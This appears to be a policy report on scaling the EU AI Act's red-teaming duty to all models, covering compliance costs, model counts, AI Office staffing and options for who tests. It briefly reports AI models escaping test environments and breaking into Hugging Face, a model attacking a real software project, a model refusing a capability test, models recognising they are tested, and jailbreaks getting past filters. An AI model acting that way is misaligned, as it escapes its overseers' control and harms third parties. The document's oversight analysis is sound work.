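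Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the Act's research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more broadly that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Commission would have an easier case if an escaped model came from the same training run as a product on the EU market, because its guidelines count the two as one model.

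Herbosch notes that OpenAI reported its incident to both the AI Office and the public. If the Commission's interpretation prevails, providers would have to include the danger of their tests in the risk assessment that those tests are meant to inform.

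## What testing every model would cost, and how the duty could be scaled

Hacker thought providers could afford universal red teaming, relying on an estimate that compliance would cost about 1% of their development spending. That estimate is reasonably accurate for the large companies it describes, but for a small developer the same work could cost more than the final training run.

### The 2023 estimate

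The figure comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published shortly before the last round of negotiations on the Act. The Future Society took the strictest text then on the table, Article 28b of Parliament's draft, and estimated what it would add to the costs companies already had. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP there were three items:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five people work for three months. Two are professional red-teamers on €424,906 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in Anthropic's job advertisements, and three are operations and legal staff on €200,000.
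- **External evaluation, €101,162.** Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day, their organisation charges a flat €30,000, and the equivalent of one and a half of the provider's own staff spend a month helping them. The sum includes a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation.
- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** This comes mostly from the Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk AI systems.

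The total is about €824,000, which The Future Society put at 1.34% of the investment in such a model. The cost grows slowly with model size because The Future Society assumed that ten times more training compute makes the internal evaluation a third longer, and that documentation costs everyone the same. At 10^26 FLOP, the total is €1.41 million, less than twice as much, while the hardware costs a hundred times more, so the share of investment falls to 0.07%.

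Several of the assumptions are cautious, such as the use of San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times the European level. The Future Society described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope, and it recommended stricter rules only for models from 10^24 FLOP upwards. Hacker used the figure to support a wider duty than it was meant for.

### What the percentage leaves out

The low percentage depends heavily on The Future Society's estimate of total investment, by which it divided the cost. It added half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, about €41.4 million, to the investment in every model, regardless of size. That sum is more than two thirds of the total for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, though few small developers spend that much on staff.

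Recalculating the shares without labour, and extending the same assumptions down to 10^23 FLOP, gives:

| Training compute | Bill | Share of total investment | Share without labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 0.51% |
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.36% | 4.3% |
| 10^23 FLOP (extrapolated) | €0.73 million | 1.7% | 38% |

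(The 1.36% differs from the published 1.34% only because of rounding.) For the largest models, including labour makes no difference. For the smallest models in the Commission's general-purpose category, testing would take a negligible share of the budget if labour is included and more than a third if it is not. Leaving out labour overstates the burden, because developers have to pay staff to build the model. For a developer that spends €5 million in total, including staff, testing would cost about 16% of that amount.

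The investment figure also assumes that developers buy their chips. That was plausible in 2023, when cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for a leading model, but a developer can now rent enough chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a final run of 10^25 FLOP implies about $700,000 for one of 10^24. The compliance bill, roughly $895,000 at the exchange rate The Future Society used, would be larger. (The $700,000 excludes staff and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run.)

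A developer with no red team would pay more than this estimate, because the five-person team comes on top of the red teaming that the companies in the study were already doing. But a duty only to red-team would cost less, since it would not require a new quality management system, and a company with several models would set up such a system only once anyway. The two evaluation items alone come to €464,000, or 9% of a €5 million budget.

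Testing burdens small developers most because little of its cost depends on the size of the model. Someone has to write the scenarios, find a biologist and agree on what counts as a success, whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion. Only the cost of running the model is lower for a small one, and it is often the smallest item. Even a full-length attempt at UK AISI's simulated network with Opus 4.5 costs only $85, compared with $3,000 for a day of an expert's time.

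Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that holds and the cost of testing stays the same, testing will take nearly three times as large a share of the training budget a year later.

The companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed in 2025 complained that the Act burdens smaller firms disproportionately. The study records responses to the Act that include "calculated non-compliance" and positioning a business to minimise its exposure to the rules. The interviews were few and covered the whole Act, not red teaming in particular, but a duty that costs a small firm a tenth of its budget seems likely to make both responses more common.

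### What testing costs now

Developers seldom publish what they spend on red teaming, but they do publish some of the work involved. Pricing that work at The Future Society's $3,000 a day gives a rough idea of current costs, though rates may well have risen since 2023:

| Exercise | Work involved | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs' attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 | 74 hours | $28,000 |
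| One risk at the Code of Practice's example length | Three people for 20 business days | $180,000 |
| The red team for Tarn, one harm | 75 person-days | $225,000 |
| All four specified risks at the same length | Three people for 80 business days | $720,000 |

The three-person team is an assumption, but the cost in the last row still exceeds that of The Future Society's internal and external evaluations combined. Computing can add as much again at the top end. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour.

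Red teaming every model could cost anywhere from under $30,000 to well over $1 million per model, depending on how the law defines the term. If legislators leave it undefined, providers will decide how much to spend, and small ones will choose the low end.

Automation makes some of this cheaper. In the Tarn exercise, a language model graded the attacks first, which saved the fraud investigators 84% of the reading. Rerunning an existing set of attacks on a new model costs little beyond the computing. But people still have to decide which harms to look for, write the scoring rules and check the grader. If the duty covered every model and each provider worked alone, providers would repeat this preparation hundreds of times, even though they could share most of it.

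### How many models there would be

When The Future Society wrote its estimate, it counted ten models from private companies above 10^24 FLOP, two of them above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

To make their forecast, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They point out that the forecast isn't a count of models under the Act, because some will never reach the EU market, while companies that modify a model may have duties of their own.

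Records are less complete for models trained with less compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, of which only 156 met its criteria for a notable model. Forecasts based on notable models therefore miss at least half of the models that a universal duty would add.

Nobody seems to have published a full count for late 2026, but it is possible to make a rough one:

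| Trained with more than | Mid-2025 | December 2026, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, plus 22 borderline cases | 50–85 |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 100, estimated | 170–200 |
| 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 | 480–650 |

The top row starts from Epoch AI's list. The row's estimate for 2026 assumes steady growth from Kumar and Manning's 30 models to their forecast for 2028, and the median path gives about 60. The bottom row assumes growth of 30% to 58% a year, and the higher figure is the rate that median path implies. The middle row is the geometric mean of the other two. Using that mean assumes that the number of models falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Any of these estimates could be wrong by half.

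Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. That list should eventually provide a better count of the upper group, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

A universal duty would thus cover roughly eight to ten times as many models as the present one, adding about 500. Testing each added model once, at €464,000 per model, would cost about €232 million. That is a small sum for an industry that spends billions on computing, but the companies that spend billions would pay little of it, because their biggest models are already covered.

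### Who would read the results

The AI Office would have to supervise all this. Stan reported just before enforcement began that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Other published figures cover different parts of the office. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary reply in which Virkkunen said the whole office had more than 140 staff and its AI safety unit over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the safety and compliance units together.

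McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported in July that the office would gain 38 staff, and Politis expects about 40 new posts across the two units during 2027. These are probably much the same posts. They may be slow to fill, since Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes how hard it is to find specialists who are EU citizens and willing to move to Brussels. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

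If all 36 people in the evaluation unit spent 220 working days a year only examining models, they would provide 7,920 person-days. That would allow 132 person-days for each of 60 models. Adding another 500 models would reduce this to about 14 person-days each, which is less than the Code of Practice suggests for a single evaluation by the provider.

In practice the office has much less time, because it has other work. It sent its August information requests to more than 30 providers, according to the news site Forkast, and it has to read the answers. According to a European Parliament summary, it will also have sole authority over AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, except in some sectors that have their own supervisors.

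Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). With that many, the office could spend about 63 staff days a year on each of 560 models, but by 2030 there will be far more than 560. AI Founders expects that with 36 officials, enforcement will follow complaints instead of systematic checks. Under a universal duty, most red-team reports would then go unread unless something went wrong. The duty might still make providers look for flaws, but they would have little reason to do the work well if they expected no one to read their reports.

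### China's test for public services

China already requires testing regardless of model size. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers public chatbots. The rule applies to the service, not the model as such, and does not cover research or internal use.

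The technical standard TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, set out the test in February 2024. (A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.) TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, commercial wrongdoing and content that violates "core socialist values". The provider can run the test itself or hire someone else. The figures in TC260-003 are:

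| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

This is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, because nobody has to adapt an attack to the model's replies. But unlike the EU's duty, it sets a common pass mark, so two companies with the same result get the same verdict, and it prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

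The pass marks are lenient, though. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, or after answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. These failure rates might be tolerable for rude remarks, but hardly for instructions that could kill people.

China's registration scheme has at least proved workable. The country's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Applications that only call a registered model go through a lighter local procedure, so small firms building on someone else's model avoid the full one.

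It is much harder to say whether the rule makes anyone safer. In FAR.AI's test, DeepSeek's V4-Pro blocked direct harmful requests but gave way to simple attacks, as one might expect if its developer had prepared for direct questions. But FAR.AI didn't set out to measure the effect of Chinese law, and DeepSeek might have trained the model in the same way without it. GLM-5.2, also Chinese, resisted public jailbreaks fairly well, so the rule doesn't seem to prevent good safeguards, though V4-Pro's results show that it doesn't guarantee them. The rule also serves political censorship, so a high pass rate partly measures something that the EU wouldn't want to test for.

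### A short test for all, a full exercise for some

The EU could use the cheap common test only to decide which models need a full red-team exercise. Every provider would run the same short set of attacks, and models that did badly would then undergo the full exercise. Specialists would prepare the attacks once, and providers would pay mainly to run them and check the answers.

The average cost per model would be

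c + [r × s + (1 − r) × f] × T

where c is the cost of the short test, T the cost of the full exercise, r the share of models with a serious problem, s the chance that the short test flags such a model, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one.

This example assumes that the short test costs €20,000 and the full exercise €464,000, that 2% of models have a serious problem, and that the short test flags 80% of those and 8% of the rest. All these figures are invented except the €464,000. For 500 models, giving everyone the short test and only flagged models the full exercise would cost about €32 million, compared with €232 million for giving them all the full exercise. Ten models would have a serious problem, and the short test would miss two of them. A more sensitive short test that flagged 95% of the models with serious problems and 30% of the rest would bring the total to about €83 million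 and would probably miss one model or none.

The two missed models might not be random, because a provider can train its model on questions the provider already knows, and the model may recognise the test. Keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them often would help prevent such training, but questions written in advance don't cover weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

The short test for dangerous capabilities would need a version of the model with its refusals removed, which adds a little work for the provider (it cost €200 for Tarn). Tests for illegal content, hijacked agents and bad advice to people in distress should use the published version.

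This design suits the evidence on smaller models fairly well. A short test can detect most of the harms that clearly occur below the threshold, while the dangerous capabilities that need specialists to test seem to be concentrated among models close to it. The design could still miss a narrow biological skill that a general set of questions doesn't cover.

### Reusing a base model's results

Most model variants differ only slightly from a model that a provider has already tested. The Code of Practice lets providers of systemic-risk models skip some work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a tested one. A universal duty could let anyone who modifies a model do the same.

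This would stop the number of models that need testing from growing into the thousands if lawmakers extended the duty to fine-tuned models. It would save nothing on the 500 models counted above, because Epoch AI counts new training runs and leaves out fine-tuned versions.

It could also miss the changes that matter. The copy of Tarn that stopped refusing came from a tested model, and so would any version that a company accidentally spoiled while training it on insurance law. GLM-5.3 is a more serious case. Its gains in hacking apparently all came from later training, so a provider relying on the base model's test results would have missed them.

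A safer rule would let the provider reuse the scenarios, prompts and scoring rules but require it to run the tests again. Rerunning an automated test is cheap, and a change in the score shows what to investigate. Hacker and Holweg propose roughly this method for finding out whether the original provider or the modifier caused a fault.

### Paying for small firms

Public funding could cover the fixed cost of testing for firms that can't afford it. Hacker and colleagues call for lasting financial and technical support for smaller companies, though not specifically for red teaming. If half of the 500 models came from small firms, testing that half would cost about €16 million under the two-step design and €116 million if every model had a full exercise.

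Public funding for tests wouldn't exempt any model, so it would leave no new gap in coverage. But the provider would still have to pay to fix any problems the tests found, and a firm that can't afford a test may not be able to afford the fixes either. Public funding also wouldn't increase the number of testers, and the biologists testing a weaker model might do more good testing a stronger one.

It would also be hard to decide who qualifies for free testing. Training gets cheaper every year, so a company with few staff can build a capable model, and many small developers of open models are outside Europe. EU taxpayers might object to paying for tests of a Chinese start-up's model, but if Europeans will download it anyway, testing it would protect them just as much as testing a European one.

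### Exempting non-commercial releases

An exemption like the one Stability AI wanted would spare the people least able to bear the burden of testing, but it would also exempt any dangerous model that a researcher or volunteer gives away. It would need a strict definition of "non-commercial" too, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are clearly businesses even though they publish their weights for anyone to download.

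The AI Office, or a body it funds, could avoid this problem by downloading open-weight models once they are public and running the short test itself. Volunteer developers would have no paperwork, and officials would still learn whether a model needed attention. But the results would come after publication, when nobody can recall the copies, so this approach suits harms that build up gradually but works badly for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. It would therefore make sense to end the exemption at some level of compute. One option is 10^24 FLOP, where The Future Society wanted stricter rules to begin, because few developers at that scale are volunteers.

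### Letting the threshold move

Another option is to test fewer models thoroughly. Kumar and Manning also modelled a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this threshold through 2028, whereas the number above a fixed threshold rises faster every year. An office with 36 evaluators could properly examine 14 to 16 models a year.

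A threshold that moves with the frontier would eventually exempt models that are still dangerous. A model that can help someone attack a hospital network would fall below the threshold without becoming any less harmful, and so in time would its more capable successors. A short test for every model below the threshold would partly solve this problem, because a model's results could still bring it back into full red teaming.

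## Who should perform the tests

Providers may test their own models under the Act. Recital 114 calls for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and Article 55 doesn't rule out tests that the provider's own employees design, run and grade. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept more outside scrutiny.

### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

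Appendix 3.5 of the code requires independent external evaluators to test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the provider's own tests. It allows two exceptions. A provider doesn't need external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it started looking early and still couldn't find anyone qualified. It could show this with a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. A provider that relies on the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

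To qualify, evaluators must know the risk in question and have experience of testing models. They need proper information security and must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The company must give them access, time and resources to the same standard that the code sets for internal teams. It may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission, because it could then block the specific attacks it saw before the evaluators had finished.

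Measure 3.5 covers the period after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if there is any. It must also publish its criteria for selecting them. It may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against them by legal or technical means, presumably including suing them or closing their accounts.

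Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger public safety, use their findings as a threat or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (six weeks), unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would make the systemic risk materially worse. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 within about three months, so a company could keep a damaging result private for about half a model's time as the newest version.

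Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker publication rights. They control the publication of their findings only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The company must include any available reports from them in its Model Report.

Companies have objected that the code requires more than the Act. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he did not single out external testing. The objection has some merit for external testing, because recital 114 appears to offer a choice between internal and external testers. But recitals aren't binding, and the recital's phrase "as appropriate" could mean that internal testing is sometimes not enough. Article 55 also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, which may include external testing if the leading developers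 use it. A provider that objects to Appendix 3.5 can decline to sign the code and show compliance in another way, but it would lose that option if lawmakers wrote the requirement into the Act.

### Four possible testers

Besides its own staff and a firm that it hires, a provider's model could be tested by academic researchers whom a regulator has vetted, or by a public body. Each has different strengths:

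| | Provider's own team | Hired evaluator | Vetted researchers | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model best but may share its makers' assumptions | Knows many models and attacks | Know their subject well, with uneven experience of testing | Can use classified information about real attackers |
| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law or the provider grants | Legal powers, or a download |
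| Independence | Lowest | Depends on who chooses and pays | High, unless the provider funds their work | High towards the company, lower towards the government |
| Secrecy | Easiest to maintain | By contract, though staff may also see competitors' models | Difficult, because researchers need to publish | A legal duty |
| Capacity | Large at big developers, often none at small ones | Scarce | Irregular | Depends on the budget |

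Hacker would have vetted researchers perform the tests, modelled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that article, researchers who want data from a very large platform apply to a national regulator instead of the platform. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

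In an AI version, the provider couldn't choose a friendly tester or drop a critical one. But researchers apply when they have a question and a grant, which may be months after a release, so a provider that needs a result by a certain date can't rely on them. They would also probably concentrate on famous models. The promise to publish suits research on discrimination much better than research on biological weapons.

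Outside testers aren't necessarily more careful. One outside partner built the evaluations behind all four of Anthropic's incidents, and UK AISI, a public body, ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has recruited external red-teamers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company chooses them. OpenAI's staff first decide which areas to test, based on early results and on who might misuse the model, then look for people with suitable expertise. They vary the group by profession, education, age, gender, location and language. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power when testing GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias in pictures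 when testing DALL-E 3. The testers can be individuals, academic groups or specialised firms, and they can suggest further areas once they have started.

Testers have found problems that OpenAI could act on. Those testing GPT-4o's speech mode discovered that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Others got past DALL-E's filter on sexual images by asking for harmless things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before release.

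OpenAI also decides which version the testers see. An early version without safeguards can reveal raw abilities, but it is awkward to use and the results may be obsolete by release. The released product is the most realistic target, but the public is already using it.

After the exercise, OpenAI's staff decide which findings break its policies and whether a policy needs changing. So OpenAI sets the questions, picks the testers and judges the results. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, which is plausible, but this arrangement leaves much of the conflict in place. They also write that red teaming should be paired with "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

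They list other limits. The results describe a model at one moment, and the model may change soon afterwards. Testers can suffer psychological harm, and seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage in their research or business. A published jailbreak can help criminals. As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The method also takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may not be able to use it at scale, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants every small provider to use it.

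### How much outsiders get to see

The code promises evaluators "adequate" access without fixing what that means for a particular model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do | Information they receive | When it might suit |
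|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Also inspect the model's full internal activity and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

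Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the code's terms, with AL1 as today's best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as something more innovative. Because the code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, AL2 would be the natural level for a full assessment of a leading model under their reading, but that reading doesn't bind the AI Office.

Grey-box access can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a 32% chance once it has written the ones before. The chance of the whole answer is

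0.32^10 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. A black-box tester would need some 90,000 requests to see it once on average. A grey-box tester can feed in the answer, read off the ten probabilities and multiply them. This covers only one exact wording, and the model could give the same instructions in many others, so the true risk is higher than the calculated one.

White-box access lets evaluators remove a model's refusals on their own, so they don't have to trust that the company's helpful-only version is as capable as the real one. It also lets them look for signs that the model has recognised that it is being tested.

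Giving evaluators more access creates risks for the company. They can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them, as Google feared in 2023. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have mostly solved such problems with temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and document rooms that nobody may take files out of. But a ten-person developer may have nobody to spare to set up these safeguards.

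Ahmad and colleagues see less need for deep access. They think it may help with thorough elicitation and research into a model's inner workings, but black-box red teaming can assess the risks of deployment well enough. This is reasonable for a chatbot that the public can reach only through a text box, because attackers have the same access. It doesn't hold for a model like Tarn, which anyone can download and retrain.

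The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers in 2025 shows what outsiders actually received. It relies partly on the companies' own answers to a survey, and the figure for Anthropic's testing time comes from Charnock and colleagues:

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access | Deepest access | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | An early version, through an online connection | After company review |
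| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base version | Company approval needed for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off | Google's staff rated the findings and wrote internal reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version | After company review |
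| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not given | Helpful-only or base version | Free after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

All of this is black-box access as Charnock and colleagues define it. GPT-5's testers had at most 15 business days, while the code gives 20 as an example. One of the nine was Microsoft's red team, which is skilled but hardly disinterested, since Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

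These arrangements were voluntary, and companies can change them from one release to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, as Martino Lena recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. UK AISI did test a version of Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each decision, but the public had to rely on the company to decide.

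### Who chooses and who pays

The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but it doesn't specify when payment becomes dependence. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators for their time, which seems unavoidable if they are to spend weeks on the work. An evaluator can probably risk displeasing a developer that provides a tenth of its income, but not one that provides half. Only a handful of companies build leading models, so many evaluators may rely on one of them for a share closer to half.

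The provider also chooses the evaluator. It must explain the choice in its Model Report by citing the evaluator's qualifications, but it can replace a strict evaluator with an equally qualified, more lenient one for the next evaluation.

Researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, would divide the red teaming of models with systemic risk among four independent parties, so that each has a reason to do its work properly. Under the *ZEW Proposal for Evaluating Risky Generative AI*, one body organises the exercise, a red team attacks the model, and validators decide whether each reported failure is genuine. The fourth party is the developer's team, and the developer pays. The researchers hope that this would create a market for specialised testers.

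The bill is smaller when the testers find fewer failures, so the developer has an incentive to look for them first. How strong that incentive is depends on the price. If the developer pays b for each confirmed failure and the red team has a chance v of finding a given one, the developer saves on average

b × v

by finding it beforehand. With a price of €2,000 and a 50% chance, both invented, that is €1,000, which buys little more than a third of a day of an outside expert's time at The Future Society's rate. The price would have to be several times higher to change what a company does. High prices would in turn tempt the red team to report hundreds of trivial variations of one flaw, which is why the scheme needs validators who don't share in the payment.

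ZEW's researchers compare their scheme to financial auditing, where companies also pay outsiders to check them, but the comparison is less reassuring than they suggest. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. EY, a leading audit firm, had approved its accounts for years. The ZEW proposal would improve on financial auditing only if the organiser, not the developer, chose the red team.

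American companies are moving towards the audit model. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This could be a change for Meta, which had mentioned no outside testers in 2025. But an auditor can check a company's procedures without attacking its model. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might be expected to check those controls.

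Outside experts who grade by a developer's rules also inherit the judgements behind those rules, good or bad. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it is a judgement about which mistake to prefer, and that OpenAI's system card doesn't distinguish it from a technical choice.

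### How the EU tests its banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires red teaming and regulates who does it. The act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and it requires some of them to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack the firm, and they attack the live systems behind its critical functions. The firm proposes which functions to include, and its supervisor must approve the scope.

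Article 27 requires testers to have an excellent reputation and proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. They also need an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

A firm may use its own staff under further conditions. The supervisor must approve the arrangement and check that the team has enough resources and no conflict of interest. The threat intelligence, which determines what the attackers will try, must come from outside the firm. The firm must also use external testers for every third test. The largest banks, those that the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only external testers.

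Most of this could work for AI models. The rule on threat intelligence is especially useful because it separates writing the scenario from carrying out the attack. In Tarn's case, an outside expert on bank fraud would decide what the two fraudsters want and can afford, and the company's engineers could carry out much of the attack. That would be cheaper than hiring a whole team and would still prevent the company from choosing an easy opponent.

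The three-year interval wouldn't work. If a developer released a new model every three months and used outsiders for every third test, outsiders would test its models only once every nine months, and the two models released in between would have no outside testing. Bank testing is also more mature. Accreditation bodies have long certified penetration testers, but there is still little agreement on what qualifies someone to test whether a model would deceive its operators.

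The banking law requires this kind of red teaming only from firms that supervisors select for their importance to the financial system, their risks and their technical maturity. Other firms must have a programme of simpler tests, such as vulnerability scans. The testers must be independent but can come from inside or outside the firm. The smallest firms have even lighter duties.

### Testers from the state

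Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models itself. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act if the documents it requested aren't sufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks in an upper-level model, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine.

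This solves the problems of choice and payment, since the provider controls neither. But it is only a power to investigate, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will test a model before release. It also does little about smaller models at present, because the AI Office can evaluate a model only to check its provider's existing duties, and for smaller models those don't include adversarial testing. If lawmakers extended the duty to test to all providers, the same power would automatically cover it.

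The AI Office would need people who can use that power. Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She said proper testing required highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time. The office's small evaluation unit could make serious use of Article 92 only a few times a year unless it relied heavily on outside experts.

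Other EU bodies have begun testing without using the Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is comparing Chinese models with American and European ones on its own secure computers. It hasn't asked the Chinese developers for special access, because it can download their models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple of Chinese models. These aren't really red-team exercises, and a Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's work. But they show that a public body can test an open-weight model with white-box access whenever it chooses, without the developer's cooperation.

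Hungary wants officials to have a much larger role in overseeing the leading developers. In October 2026 it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who would take part while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026) reports that on 1 December the country's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, noted that Amodei had made similar suggestions but said that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough.

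Experts inside the laboratory would see more than any evaluator in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. They could have noticed that OpenAI's models were escaping from their test environment in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the EU would need new legal powers for this. Article 92 provides access to a model but no right to direct its training, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Most of the laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials can't enter at will. Experts who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's view of its problems.

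The political demand is mostly for more control of the strongest models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Nobody could place a resident team in each of several hundred small companies.

### Who could test hundreds of small providers

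Extending Appendix 3.5 to every model would almost immediately require more testers than are available. Assigning three evaluators to each of 500 models for 20 business days to test one risk would take 30,000 person-days, or about 136 people working full time for a year. Testing all four of the code's specified risks would take about 545 people. Most small providers would put out a public call, receive no answer and use the exception for companies that can't find an evaluator, so the requirement would have little practical effect. The code invites small companies to ask the AI Office for help, but says only that the office "may provide" it.

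Having the providers' own teams run all the tests is the only arrangement without a queue, but it also gives outsiders the least information. A small developer may have no red team, and its founder may be grading a test that the company's next investment depends on.

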